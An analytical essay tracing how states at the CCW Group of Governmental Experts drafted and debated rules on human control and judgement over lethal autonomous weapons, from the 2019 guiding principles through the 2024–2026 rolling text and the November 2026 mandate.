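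The case for new law is clearest if a machine can cause less unlawful harm than a person, because a requirement to control effects might then leave people with very little to do during an attack. Human Rights Watch has argued that existing law would still require human judgement because of the Martens Clause, which protects people in cases that treaties do not cover, by reference to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch believes that humanity requires compassion, which machines lack, and that public unease about machines deciding to kill is evidence of the public conscience.

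Critics reply that a weapon without emotions may treat civilians more humanely, and that public opinion in surveys is not unanimous. States and lawyers also disagree on whether the clause creates legal duties or only offers moral guidance. The SIPRI researchers thought it would be difficult to derive any particular degree of human involvement from the clause. States that want a person to decide even when a machine would do less harm therefore have a stronger case for proposing a new rule than for claiming that one already exists.

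## Why the vagueness of human-machine interaction made it hard to apply

Principle (c) of 2019 does not specify how much human-machine interaction is enough, who must ensure it or when, and it is not binding. Armed forces often apply rules that are vague about how much is enough. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, for example, requires "feasible" precautions, which nobody can quantify. But Article 57 is binding, places the duty on those who plan or decide on an attack, and applies before and during the attack, so a court can assess whether a particular commander did enough on a particular day.

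### A treaty article that everyone could obey

A drafter could turn principle (c) into law by keeping its content, replacing "should" with "shall", and putting the duty on states. The article might read: "Each party shall ensure human-machine interaction, in such forms and at such stages of a weapon's life cycle as suit the operational context and the weapon's capabilities, so that any use of autonomous weapons complies with international law."

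Two states could have opposite policies. The strict state requires an operator to watch every munition and approve each target. The permissive state launches munitions that search for targets for six hours, and nobody can contact them after launch.

The permissive state can point out that its engineers chose the target profile, its testers and lawyers reviewed the munition, and a commander picked the search area. All of this is human-machine interaction at some stage of the life cycle. It can add that enemy jamming is part of the operational context, so a radio link would be unsuitable. The strict state will find this outrageous, but it can't identify any provision of the article that the permissive state has breached.

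Both states could claim to obey the article until one of the munitions was used unlawfully, and by then the permissive state would have broken the older rules on attack anyway, so the new article would add very little to them. At most, a state would have to consider the context and the weapon's capabilities, and others could ask for evidence that it had.

The drafter has already repaired one defect, because "shall" is binding and "should" is not. Five others remain:

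- There is no threshold, so no state can have too little interaction.
- The duty falls on the state as a whole, and no commander, operator or engineer has a task.
- People could interact with the weapon's navigation and leave the selection of targets entirely to the machine.
- Work in a laboratory five years before the attack counts as much as a decision one minute before it.
- Nobody has to keep records or report anything, so outsiders can't check compliance.

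A much narrower rule might read, "The commander who orders the launch of a loitering munition shall set its search area and time limit beforehand and record both." An investigator could establish whether the commander had obeyed this rule, even though it too lacks a threshold and would allow a search area of a whole province and a time limit of six hours. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) contains some provisions of this more usable kind, such as one against significant changes to a mission's parameters without human intervention.

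### Commentaries in place of a standard

Richard Moyes saw the problem as soon as the parties had adopted the principles. In his November 2019 commentary for Article 36, he accepted principle (c) "only as a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere". He noted that the introduction to the principles presents them as guidance for the group's continued work rather than as its product.

Some governments treated the eleven principles as more than a placeholder. France and Germany presented them as a political declaration through a diplomatic initiative called the Alliance for Multilateralism. Germany even described them as a "politically binding regulation", as Sauer reports. Moyes suspected that this let the two governments claim to have delivered the political declaration they had promised. If so, they had less reason to replace the principles.

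Janis Karklins, the Latvian ambassador who chaired the GGE in 2020, was responsible for adding detail to the principles. According to FUNAG's proceedings, he told the Rio seminar that February that he could not make countries change their positions. He suggested that each state write a commentary on how it put the eleven principles into practice at home. Anything the commentaries had in common could then guide an international framework.

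Karklins took the idea from the UN's human rights treaty bodies, which write commentaries on how to implement particular treaty provisions. The two cases are only partly comparable, because the treaty bodies interpret binding treaties and each writes for all the parties to its treaty. In the GGE, each state would interpret a non-binding text for itself, and a state with a very permissive policy could describe that policy as its way of applying principle (c).

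Brazil sent in two papers in August 2020. Its roadmap proposed four lines of work, all of which were to address principle (c):

- states would share their national rules and practices;
- a network of legal experts, with UNIDIR as its hub, would look for gaps in the law;
- governments, companies, scientists and soldiers would hold conferences on legal standards for artificial intelligence;
- officials from foreign and science ministries would exchange doctrines and work on measures to build confidence.

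This plan sets out who should talk to whom. Brazil proposed that these discussions produce a protocol with a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control, so it applied the principle on interaction by using the term that "interaction" had replaced.

Brazil's second paper, on definitions, was more specific. It would allow weapons more autonomy in defence, for example against missiles that leave no time to respond. For offensive use, it proposed mandatory "greater levels of human control", especially in populated areas. People would also have to remain able to supervise an attack, intervene and deactivate the weapon. A commander could apply these criteria, although Brazil did not specify how much greater the control should be.

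The other speakers in Rio mostly listed what was still missing. Yokoyama Daiki of Japan's foreign ministry said states still needed a common understanding of several matters, including the definition of human-machine interaction. He also pointed to a passage in the GGE's 2019 report on whether human involvement at the development stage is enough, a question on which views diverged. Kathleen Lawand of the ICRC wanted the group to focus on principles (c) and (d) and derive criteria from them. She asked how predictable a weapon must be in its surroundings and how much supervision the law requires.

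Amanda Wall of the US State Department favoured working through examples. The United States had given the GGE three scenarios in 2019 and explained how the law would apply to each, and she thought states could do more of this if they were willing to share how they intended to use such weapons. Konstantin Vorontsov of the Russian foreign ministry wanted a common definition of the weapons. Without one, he warned, each state would interpret the guiding principles in its own way. He thought it was too early to discuss even a code of conduct.

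Three months after the parties adopted principle (c), the people who knew it best were still asking what it required. By 2021 states were again arguing over which term to use. Kakko records that Israel spoke of "appropriate human involvement" and the United Kingdom of "meaningful human involvement", while the United States wanted to replace "human control" with "responsible governance". Russia complained that "meaningful human control" merely politicised the discussion. The group ended the year without an agreed account of its debates. In January 2022 Kakko still considered the eleven principles the most significant milestone of the talks.

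### Ten proposals under one heading

The review conference of December 2021 asked the GGE to consider proposals and elaborate possible measures by consensus. States responded with many papers. In the UNIDIR study *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Anand and Puscas (2023) compared ten proposals from 2021 and 2022 by sorting their text into eleven themes, one of which they called "human–machine interaction/human control".

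The researchers chose that heading, so the states had not all set out to define interaction. Anand and Puscas list some form of the word "control" for nine of the ten proposals, all but Russia's. Even the joint paper by the United States and five allies used "control" and "human command and control". Human-machine interaction had become a heading for the proposals, while states wrote their actual requirements in terms of control.

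The table shows what seven of the proposals put in the folder.

| Proposal | Term for the human role | Examples of what it asks for | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile and Mexico | "Sufficient" or "meaningful" control | Constant supervision, with the ability to interrupt and deactivate the weapon | Binding treaty |
| Draft Protocol VI (Argentina, the Philippines and others) | Meaningful human control | Control through the whole life cycle, including remote or controlled deactivation | Binding protocol |
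| France, Germany and other European states | Appropriate human control | Human approval of substantial changes to the mission; deactivation unless technically not feasible | Two tiers: prohibit some weapons, regulate the rest |
| China | Human control | The ability to suspend the weapon at any time | Prohibit "unacceptable" weapons; each state decides how to regulate the rest |
| United States, United Kingdom, Japan and three others | Control; human command and control | Training, clear interfaces, rigorous testing | Existing law plus non-binding good practices |
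| United Kingdom | Human control | A list of questions for experts to answer | Non-binding manual |
| Russia | None listed | Legal training for personnel; attention to ethics | Existing law |

These differences would affect which weapons are allowed. Consider a munition that searches for radars for an hour, does not learn, and has no link for recalling it. It would fail under the proposal by Chile and Mexico because nobody could interrupt it. It might pass under the European paper if its owner could show that a link was not technically feasible. The American group would probably accept it, given good testing and limits on where and how long it searched.

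Going by Anand and Puscas's summary, the munition seems to be neither acceptable nor unacceptable under China's paper. An acceptable weapon must be one that people can suspend at any time, and they can't do that with the munition. The paper gives unacceptable weapons five basic characteristics and proposes a legal prohibition for weapons that have all five. The munition lacks two of them, indiscriminate killing and the ability to learn beyond human expectations.

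More than two years after it joined the consensus on principle (c), the United Kingdom asked what level of human understanding is acceptable and how an army would measure it, what failure rate is acceptable in testing, and how a commander might abort the weapon's use. Anyone applying the principle would have to settle questions like these.

The comparison is limited because the proposals differ in length and purpose, and a state that left something out did not necessarily oppose it. Some conflicts are explicit, though. A duty of constant supervision can't be reconciled with an exception for cases where deactivation is not feasible. Anand and Puscas did find agreement that interaction should ensure lawful use, that responsibility cannot pass to machines, and that weapons must stay within a responsible chain of human control. As they point out, this agreement derives from the guiding principles,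 so states had moved little on these points since 2019.

Of the papers in the table, only the draft Protocol VI covered compliance checks in much detail. Its parties would have met at an annual conference and reported every year on how they complied. They would also have had to register and track their weapons so that investigators could hold commanders and manufacturers accountable.

### The reports of 2022 and 2023

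The GGE adopted none of these proposals in 2022. The conclusions in the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) list the options that delegations had discussed, from a legally binding instrument to no further legal measures. They reaffirm parts of earlier documents but do not mention human-machine interaction or human control.

They do contain one sentence about people, which obliges those who plan and conduct attacks to obey IHL. It supplies much of what principle (c) lacks by identifying the people, tying their duty to planning and conducting attacks, and using the word "must". But it adds nothing to existing law, which is presumably why everyone could accept it.

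In November 2022 the parties extended the group's mandate and asked it to "intensify" its consideration of proposals. The result in May 2023 was more practical. The group called for limits on targets, duration and scope and, according to Digital Watch, for adequate training of operators. It also ruled out deploying a weapon that cannot comply with international law.

A commander can set a time limit and an instructor can run a course, so these measures are easier to apply than a duty to ensure interaction. They still lack thresholds, since a time limit could be six hours or six days. But the group had worked around its problem with the general term by listing things that people should do.

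### What vagueness achieved

Despite these problems, principle (c) was not a mistake. The United States opposed "human control" in 2019, so a neutral term gave delegations a text they could all endorse. The likely alternative was no principle on the human role. Karklins defended this approach in Rio, arguing that the group needed words that would let it make progress without anticipating decisions that belonged at the end of the process.

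A loose term also fits many weapons. Anja Dahlmann of iPRAW told the seminar that no single standard of control could address every combination of surroundings, military needs and weapon capabilities. She wanted regulation to contain general approximations that people would then specify for each case. Wall repeated the American warning that new technology could soon make standards obsolete. The worry is fair, because a rule written for the radar displays of 2003 would have been little help with a neural network's scores.

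But these two arguments support a flexible standard, which can still assign someone a task. A rule requiring a commander to set and record a munition's limits would work for a radar-hunting munition from the 1990s and for one with the latest computer vision, while letting the size of the permitted area depend on the circumstances. Only the need for political agreement required a text that also left open who must act, on which function and when.

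That agreement left each side free to interpret human-machine interaction in its own way, so the disagreement reappeared whenever anyone tried to define the term in more detail.

### Was vagueness the real obstacle?

Kakko argues that debates over terms had stalled the negotiations, and hoped that states could move on to the regulation itself if they accepted "meaningful human control" in at least a rudimentary form. If Kakko is right about the cause of the delay, a better term in 2019 might have shortened the negotiations by years.

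One objection is that meaningful human control is no clearer. Wall told the Rio seminar that there had been almost as many descriptions of human control in the GGE as delegations in the room. Puscas likewise counts the meaning of control, and how to put it into practice, among the group's most contentious topics. In their 2022 roadmap, supporters including Argentina and the Philippines described meaningful human control as "context-based, dynamic, multidimensional and situation-dependent", which would not tell a commander what to do. Others reject the complaint, including one delegate who insisted, in a debate transcribed by the United Nations, that human control was "not new or vague" but the result of more than ten years of discussion.

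The objection is partly right, because Article 36's version of meaningful human control fills several gaps in principle (c) by covering individual attacks and the people who plan them. But it doesn't supply a threshold or a means of checking. Had states adopted it in 2019, they would still have had to negotiate most of what they were negotiating in 2022, though they would have started from the shared premise that there can be too little control. The states that resisted the term did so partly because of that premise, so they were unlikely to accept the term just to save time.

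Sauer puts more weight on military interest. Autonomous weapons can work without a constant radio link, react faster than remotely controlled ones, and let one person operate dozens or hundreds of systems. The major powers were reluctant to give up these advantages, and India saw a chance to catch up with them. Sauer rejects the idea that the talks stalled for lack of a definition of autonomous weapons, and says some states deliberately complained about the missing definition to justify delaying.

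Sauer still gives the problem of language as one of two reasons why regulation is difficult. The other is military value. States have to describe how people and machines should share the work of targeting, which diplomats had little practice in writing about. This is a different problem from defining a category of weapon, and principle (c) is a good example of the difficulty.

The history of the CCW mostly supports the explanation based on military interest. Cluster munitions are physical objects that a drafter can describe, yet Karklins reminded the seminar that the convention's expert group on them also ended without a result. The consensus rule alone does not explain such failures, because the same convention produced a ban on blinding laser weapons. Sauer attributes that success to blinding lasers being an exotic capability that states could give up with little military disadvantage.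 The consensus rule seems to prevent agreement mainly when a state with a veto wants the weapon.

The proposals of 2022 provide more direct evidence, since precise texts should have helped if vagueness had been the main obstacle. By July the group had a draft protocol with articles on prohibitions, regulations and compliance, and a list of concrete good practices from the American group. It adopted neither. The protocol may have failed because it was binding, but the good practices were voluntary. They met resistance because many supporters of a treaty accepted voluntary measures only as a complement to international rules.

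States also disagreed where the wording was hardly in dispute. Anand and Puscas found that all ten proposals treated weapons that cannot be used lawfully as prohibited. But some states thought existing law already covered the point, while others wanted a new rule. A better term for the human role would not have settled that disagreement.

The vagueness of "human-machine interaction" therefore explains why nobody could apply principle (c) as it stood. It explains much less well why states failed for years to replace the principle with something better. The evidence on motives is indirect, because governments rarely admit that they are protecting a weapons programme, and conceptual confusion and military interest can reinforce each other. But in 2022 the United States endorsed detailed practices on testing, training and interfaces on the condition that they stayed voluntary, so it could accept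 precise wording that was not binding.

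## The wording of the draft rules from 2024 to 2026

In 2023 the parties asked the GGE to formulate, by consensus, a set of elements for an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The group could therefore draft rules without deciding whether they would be legally binding. Robert in den Bosch, its chair from 2024, put the elements into the rolling text and kept revising it until the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The wording on the human role changed several times during these revisions.

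### The drafts side by side

The rolling text of 26 July 2024, which Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) reproduces in full, covered control and judgement in separate sentences. Control was "needed" to uphold compliance with international law, and human judgement was "essential" to ensure it. By 18 December 2025 the GGE on LAWS had combined them in one phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The September 2026 report refers to "control and human judgement".

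| | 26 July 2024 | 18 December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Control "needed", human judgement "essential" | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Ban on weapons that operate without it | Yes | No separate ban | Not in the chair's summary |
| Measures | States "must" take them | States "should" take them | Delegations disagreed on whether the list was mandatory |
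| Predictability and reliability | Required | Not mentioned | In the draft on 2 September, reportedly deleted on the last day |
| Ethical considerations | Not mentioned | "Due regard" | Reportedly deleted on the last day |
| Manufacture and transfer of unlawful weapons | Not mentioned | States "shall refrain", with exceptions | Removed on 3 September |

Several versions came between those in the first two columns. Digital Watch summarises the version of 8 November 2024 as treating human control and judgement as essential. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists another of 26 November 2024, revisions in March 2025 and a full update on 12 May. The 2025 drafts used "context-appropriate" for both judgement and control. The July 2024 definition had already referred to "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement".

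That definition also covered weapons that need only "nominal human input" after activation, so an army could not have exempted a weapon by adding a button that its operator pressed by reflex. The December 2025 definition has no such clause. It covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, so a weapon that waits for a reflexive button press might fall outside it.

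The July 2024 draft also prohibited autonomous weapons "that operate without appropriate control or human judgement". This was close to Article 36's idea of control as a standard that a weapon can fail, although the draft did not define "appropriate". The December 2025 draft drops this prohibition but keeps, in similar words, the earlier draft's prohibition on using weapons if their effects cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. A state that objected to a weapon would therefore have to argue about its effects and could no longer rely on the lack of control alone.

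In 2024 Article 36 expected states to weaken the text and thought they were unlikely to agree on it. They did weaken it, but all 128 parties joined the consensus in 2026.

Neither the July 2024 draft nor the December 2025 draft mentions human-machine interaction, and only the later one mentions interfaces. It calls for states to provide "understandable human-machine interfaces", together with training and instructions, to promote accountability and reduce the risk of "unintended engagements", a term the United States had used in its 2018 paper.

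The drafts keep much of what interaction used to cover but call it judgement and control. The December draft asks for these "across the lifecycle", where principle (c) had placed interaction. The draft that delegations debated in September 2026 had a paragraph that used context to guide control and human judgement. Context covered the circumstances of an operation and the nature and abilities of the whole weapon system, the same factors that principle (c) lists for determining the quality and extent of human-machine interaction.

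The older term remained in use around the talks. UNODA (2026) lists a March side event at which SIPRI presented research on buying military AI. The event's description refers to procurement as the phase when requirements for human-machine interaction are specified. Another side event, in September, had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

A 2025 background paper by in den Bosch discussed context-appropriate human judgement and control and the weapons' critical functions. That year he asked delegations about the relationship between the two, and whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages a target. He circulated further thoughts on the critical functions on 5 September 2025, so the question was still open after two sessions.

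Groups of states also submitted papers, and the titles suggest different starting points. Eleven European countries, including France, Germany and Norway, wrote about the "human element". The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and eight others proposed draft articles "on the basis of international humanitarian law".

Support for the rolling text grew while states were still arguing over its wording. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that Brazil, speaking for 42 countries in September 2025, called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 countries held that view.

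### What the phrase asked armies to do

"Context-appropriate human judgement and control" gives a commander no instructions. The December 2025 draft therefore listed five measures through which states should ensure it:

- **Command and legal assessment.** Forces operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command. A human assesses the legal obligations, particularly with regard to the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, and gives due regard to ethics.
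- **Limits on effects.** Those responsible for using the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. They limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- **Fixed mission parameters.** The system cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention, including through machine learning in real time.
- **An end to the mission.** Someone can deactivate the weapon in good time, "and/or" it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself.
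- **Perimeter and objects.** The weapon operates within a defined perimeter, and forces use it only against military objects.

If a crew wanted to send a loitering munition to search for radars, someone in the chain of command would first have to consider what might happen if it hit the wrong radar, or the right one beside a house. The crew would set the type of radar, the search area, the time limit and the maximum number of strikes. If the munition found nothing, it could not search outside that area. At the end of the mission, the crew would switch it off or it would destroy itself.

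This is much more useful than principle (c) because it gives tasks to the people who use the weapon and covers the selection of targets. The measures also work together, since a time limit has little effect if the software can extend it.

Because the fourth measure says "and/or", the anti-tank submunitions described earlier could satisfy it by destroying themselves if they find no target, even though nobody can stop them after release. A munition that destroys itself after six hours can still hit a bus during the first hour. In 2024 Article 36 had accepted self-destruct mechanisms as a contribution to control but warned against treating them as a solution in themselves.

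None of the five measures sets a numerical limit, so a crew could search a whole province and call it a defined perimeter. Its state would then have to explain how anyone could anticipate the effects over such an area, which is harder than showing that some form of interaction took place. But the draft worded the measures only as steps that states "should" take, so a state could also decline to explain.

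The remaining measures covered the rest of the weapon's life cycle. Under the draft, states should carry out legal reviews, test weapons in realistic simulations, train commanders and operators, and act against automation bias and bias in data. They also "must" ensure individual accountability and have internal procedures for investigating incidents. These procedures would be more useful to investigators within the armed forces than to other governments, because the draft did not require states to report to each other.

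By September 2026 the list had four measures and no longer included a separate one on a perimeter and military objects. In den Bosch had also proposed dropping the limit on the number of engagements. Norway, Nigeria, the ICRC and others wanted it back, while Denmark welcomed its removal. Norway argued that requiring a new authorisation after a set number of strikes was a very practical way to keep a weapon in line with its commander's intentions. It accepted that the broader term "scale of operation" already covered the number of strikes, but preferred to give armies the most concrete guidance possible.

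### "Control and human judgement"

The draft report that in den Bosch circulated in July 2026 referred to "human judgement and control" and clarified that this did not necessarily mean constant direct control. For the final session, he proposed reversing the order of "judgement" and "control". According to the automatic United Nations transcript, about two dozen speakers discussed his proposal in a single afternoon.

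"Human" can describe both nouns in "human judgement and control", but it describes only "judgement" in "control and human judgement". Someone could therefore argue that the second wording allows control to come from something other than a person.

Israel supported the change because it thought the old phrase, read as a single concept, suggested that people must control the system continuously while it operates. Israel pointed out that people can also exercise judgement through a weapon's design, the limits they program into it, their planning and the decision to activate it. It acknowledged that the old phrase did not rule this out.

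The United Kingdom had a different reason. It regarded the ways armies govern both their people and their equipment as control. For example, a software limit can keep a munition north of a river even when no operator is watching. The United Kingdom feared that the text would overlook such controls if it concentrated on what one person does at one point in the weapon's life cycle.

Pakistan replied that people put all such controls in place, because they set the boundaries, the duration and the target profile, and keep the ability to deactivate the weapon. It added that leaving "human" out before "control" could suggest that a machine might control itself. Later that afternoon Finland, which supported in den Bosch's proposal, did describe a machine controlling itself. It argued that an autonomous weapon's onboard intelligence and "self-control" could abort an attack at any point, even after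 people had lost the ability to do so.

The munition in Finland's example breaks off its dive when it detects people near the target, a useful safeguard that may save lives. But it follows criteria that somebody wrote earlier, and it will carry on if its sensors miss the people. Pakistan would count the safeguard as control because of the work the programmers and commanders did. If control could belong to the machine itself, an army might treat the same safeguard as a replacement for that work.

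Supporters of the old order also argued that judgement logically comes before control. The African group, Pakistan and Sri Lanka held that people must decide what the law requires before they can use control to carry it out. Japan agreed but still supported the new order. China considered judgement part of control and preferred the old phrase. Although this phrase was stronger on the human role, China also wanted weaker limits on the weapon, with the limits on duration and area removed from the measures and only the limit on types of targets kept.

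Belgium and Norway already saw the old phrase as a concession. Belgium had originally wanted "meaningful human control". Both were willing to accept the new order if the rest of the text made up for it.

None of the delegations that spoke that afternoon pointed out that the "new" word order had been used before. The July 2024 draft had repeatedly used "appropriate control and human judgment", and Article 36 had welcomed it as recognising the importance of human control. The words therefore do not have to mean less in this order. By 2026, however, Israel had publicly explained which reading it wanted to avoid, so anyone who accepted the change knew how some governments would use it.

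### Ireland's proposal and the merely procedural human

The next sentence of in den Bosch's proposal, which had a greater practical effect, allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine", based on an attack's anticipated effects, that using the weapon will comply with IHL.

Pakistan objected that the determination could replace control. A commander might study a munition's specifications, conclude in good faith that it will strike only radars away from civilians, and launch it. This determination would satisfy the paragraph even if the commander had no way to keep the munition away from a town.

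Ireland suggested wording to prevent this. Control would not have to be constant or direct, but however people exercised it, they would have to make the necessary judgement and remain able to give effect to that judgement throughout the system's operation. The commander in the example would need a geographical limit, a recall function or some other means of ensuring that the conclusion held.

Most of the resistance was to the words "throughout the operation". Singapore objected that nobody has time to intervene in air defence. Finland added that every weapon reaches a point after which it cannot be stopped, but it was willing to consider Ireland's text without "throughout the operation".

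Norway thought people needed this capacity only when the law calls for a judgement. Its amended version mentioned different stages of the weapon's life cycle and added that people might have to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Under this reading, Singapore's air-defence crew could comply by setting limits beforehand and switching off automatic mode when a civilian aircraft was due. The disagreement was therefore partly about wording, but Israel also rejected any requirement that a human make a determination for each use.

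Bangladesh was concerned that the words "directly or indirectly" could allow human involvement to become remote or merely procedural. It wanted people to exercise judgement about the circumstances in which a weapon applies force. Nigeria similarly asked for wording that excluded nominal or ineffective involvement. Under the draft wording, for example, an officer could sign a standard form before each launch without looking at the search area, and still claim to have exercised indirect control because the signature came before the attack and recorded a determination.

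The clause on "nominal human input" addressed a related problem in July 2024, but only in the definition of the weapons. Two years later, Bangladesh and Nigeria asked for a similar safeguard in the rule on control.

Delegations then disagreed over whether the measures were obligations. Israel proposed that they "can include, where appropriate" the items on the list. Bangladesh warned that such wording would turn essential safeguards into options. In den Bosch's introduction to the list left the point open, and Norway praised it for describing the measures as neither mandatory nor optional. That may have been the only wording everyone could accept, but it leaves commanders unsure whether the measures are legally required.

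The United States was more demanding on some points than its reputation in these talks might suggest. It argued that the rules on attack always require three measures: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. It considered the draft too weak for requiring only that people "can" limit those effects, because the law requires them to do so. It also proposed measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or otherwise monitor the weapon and intervene, as far as feasible.

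It favoured weaker requirements on other points. It considered the measure on mission parameters problematic, and it objected to requiring deactivation "in a timely manner" because IHL sets no general time limits on weapons. It preferred a rule from the CCW's protocol on mines, under which forces would neutralise a weapon, where feasible, once it no longer served its military purpose. A munition still searching for radars after six hours would be serving that purpose, so this rule would not work as a time limit.

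Belgium noticed a different gap, in the measure on mission parameters, which allowed a substantial change if "a human" authorised it. In Belgium's example, a munition requests permission to search a new area and an employee of its manufacturer approves. This would meet the requirement for human involvement without involving anyone who knows the battlefield. Belgium wanted someone operating the system to authorise the change.

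### Predictable and reliable, in and out of the text

The July 2024 draft required a weapon's effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". These words were gone by December 2025 but had returned by 2 September 2026, in a paragraph on understanding the weapon's capabilities and limits.

According to the UN transcript of that day's debate, Ukraine considered the requirement common sense, because any responsible commander wants a predictable and reliable weapon. Australia and Singapore wanted a qualifier such as "adequately". No weapon is perfectly predictable, and without a qualifier a state might argue that the rule required the impossible.

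The United Kingdom pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, though engineers use all of them. Engineers call a system traceable if someone can later reconstruct its data and decisions, but a diplomat might think the word meant tracing an attack to a responsible commander. The United Kingdom proposed keeping only "explainable" to describe the machine's behaviour.

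These words matter most when nobody can supervise a munition after launch. If a draft allows indirect control but drops predictability, it removes one of the best reasons to trust that control.

On the morning of 3 September, in den Bosch circulated a revised draft. According to the United Nations transcript, he kept the paragraph because many delegations valued it, and added explanations for those who did not regard the paragraph's terms as part of IHL. Armenia welcomed the safeguards on reliability. Switzerland called the revised draft the minimum for moving forward, and Brazil considered any further dilution untenable. Canada and the Republic of Korea were ready to accept the draft as it stood.

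### The last day

The draft was changed. On 4 September, Reuters reported that countries might not agree at all (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*), but they adopted the report that night.

Three weeks later the Washington Post reported that, in between, the United States and Russia had forced the removal of key safeguards, including a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) notes that the newspaper relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had seen.

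According to a fuller summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), American and Russian diplomats also removed the requirements that systems work predictably and reliably and that users consider ethics. They did so in a closed meeting, with the UN cameras off and civil society observers outside. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

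The Post's sources are anonymous, but other evidence supports much of their account. The transcripts confirm that wording on reliability was still in the draft the day before. The following week, Austria complained of late deletions but did not name the countries responsible. In den Bosch's later summary of the report mentions neither predictability nor ethics.

However, the phrase "human review of targets" may overstate what the group lost. The closest provision in the December 2025 draft required a human to assess legal obligations, particularly with regard to the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. A commander could have done that before launch, without approving any particular target. If the deleted clause came from this provision, removing it weakened the link between the law and a human decision, but the clause would not have required armies to check every target.

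The reported American position is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's own rules. 凤凰网 notes that the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons contains provisions similar to the deleted ones. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, but the government had not published it by late September. American negotiators may have wanted to avoid international wording that the new directive would contradict, but this is a guess.

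Paragraph numbers also changed during the week, which makes the debates hard to follow. The rule on control and judgement was paragraph 36 in July and 35 on 3 September, after in den Bosch had removed the paragraph on manufacture. The list of measures moved from 38 to 37, and then to 36 by the evening of 4 September, when Türkiye referred to it in the United Nations transcript. Another paragraph before the list must therefore have been deleted or merged with an adjacent one. It was probably the paragraph on context, since the text would not make sense without those on compliance and control.

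### What the group kept

In den Bosch summarised the adopted report for the parties a few days later, in a meeting that the United Nations transcribed. It contains:

- a definition of the weapons;
- a statement that IHL applies, with related prohibitions and regulations;
- a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, an explanation of how people exercise them, and a list of measures;
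- measures to reduce risk during the life cycle, on the basis that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects;
- provisions on responsibility and accountability.

The ICRC had most wanted the group to keep the definition and the prohibitions. In its August working paper, the ICRC (2026) called the definition the foundation for everything that followed and opposed narrowing it. Both remained, although the definition changed during the session.

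The text still had a measure on mission parameters. In its statement on the last evening, Türkiye said it understood this measure to permit autonomous navigation and self-protection within limits that a person had authorised. The provisions that used "must" included one on legal reviews. Türkiye read each "must" as referring only to a state's existing obligations, so it accepted no new duty to carry out reviews.

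The new requirement that people "can" understand a weapon is weaker than it looks, because a clear manual might satisfy it even if the crew had never opened the manual. Robert in den Bosch changed the paragraph on 3 September, explaining that nobody can ensure that a person actually understands something. That is true, but an army can test its operators and refuse to let those who fail launch a munition.

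The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the Dutch foreign minister announced the consensus before the text was public. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report did not fully reflect the progress of the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Austria took the same view. Türkiye had joined the consensus but did not want the group's work to be a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one.

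*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", a question that applies to the human role as well as to the definition of these weapons. The group recommended that the parties endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", the same words it used for the guiding principles in 2019. The new text is far more detailed, but the parties are as free to depart from it as they were from the principles.

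### The mandate of 21 November 2026

The parties still had to decide at their November review conference what to do with the elements. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and argued that more deliberation would not resolve the remaining disputes. Russia wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion.

*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two plans for negotiating a treaty. Seven countries from different regions proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. Six days later 163 countries voted for a UN resolution that Løvold cites as evidence of broad support for international controls.

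That support was not enough under the consensus rule. On the first day of the conference, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that the US and Russia looked set to oppose negotiations on binding rules. The conference was due to end on Friday 20 November but reached its decision on Saturday. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) describes the result as a path towards an international agreement and notes that most states favoured a binding one.

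The parties gave the GGE two years to develop an instrument by consensus and left its legal form undecided. They kept Schialer's timetable but did not adopt his "draft protocol". A protocol to the convention would bind the states that joined it, whereas an "instrument" can also be a political declaration or a set of voluntary practices. The group can now draft rules on control and human judgement, but any party can still block them.
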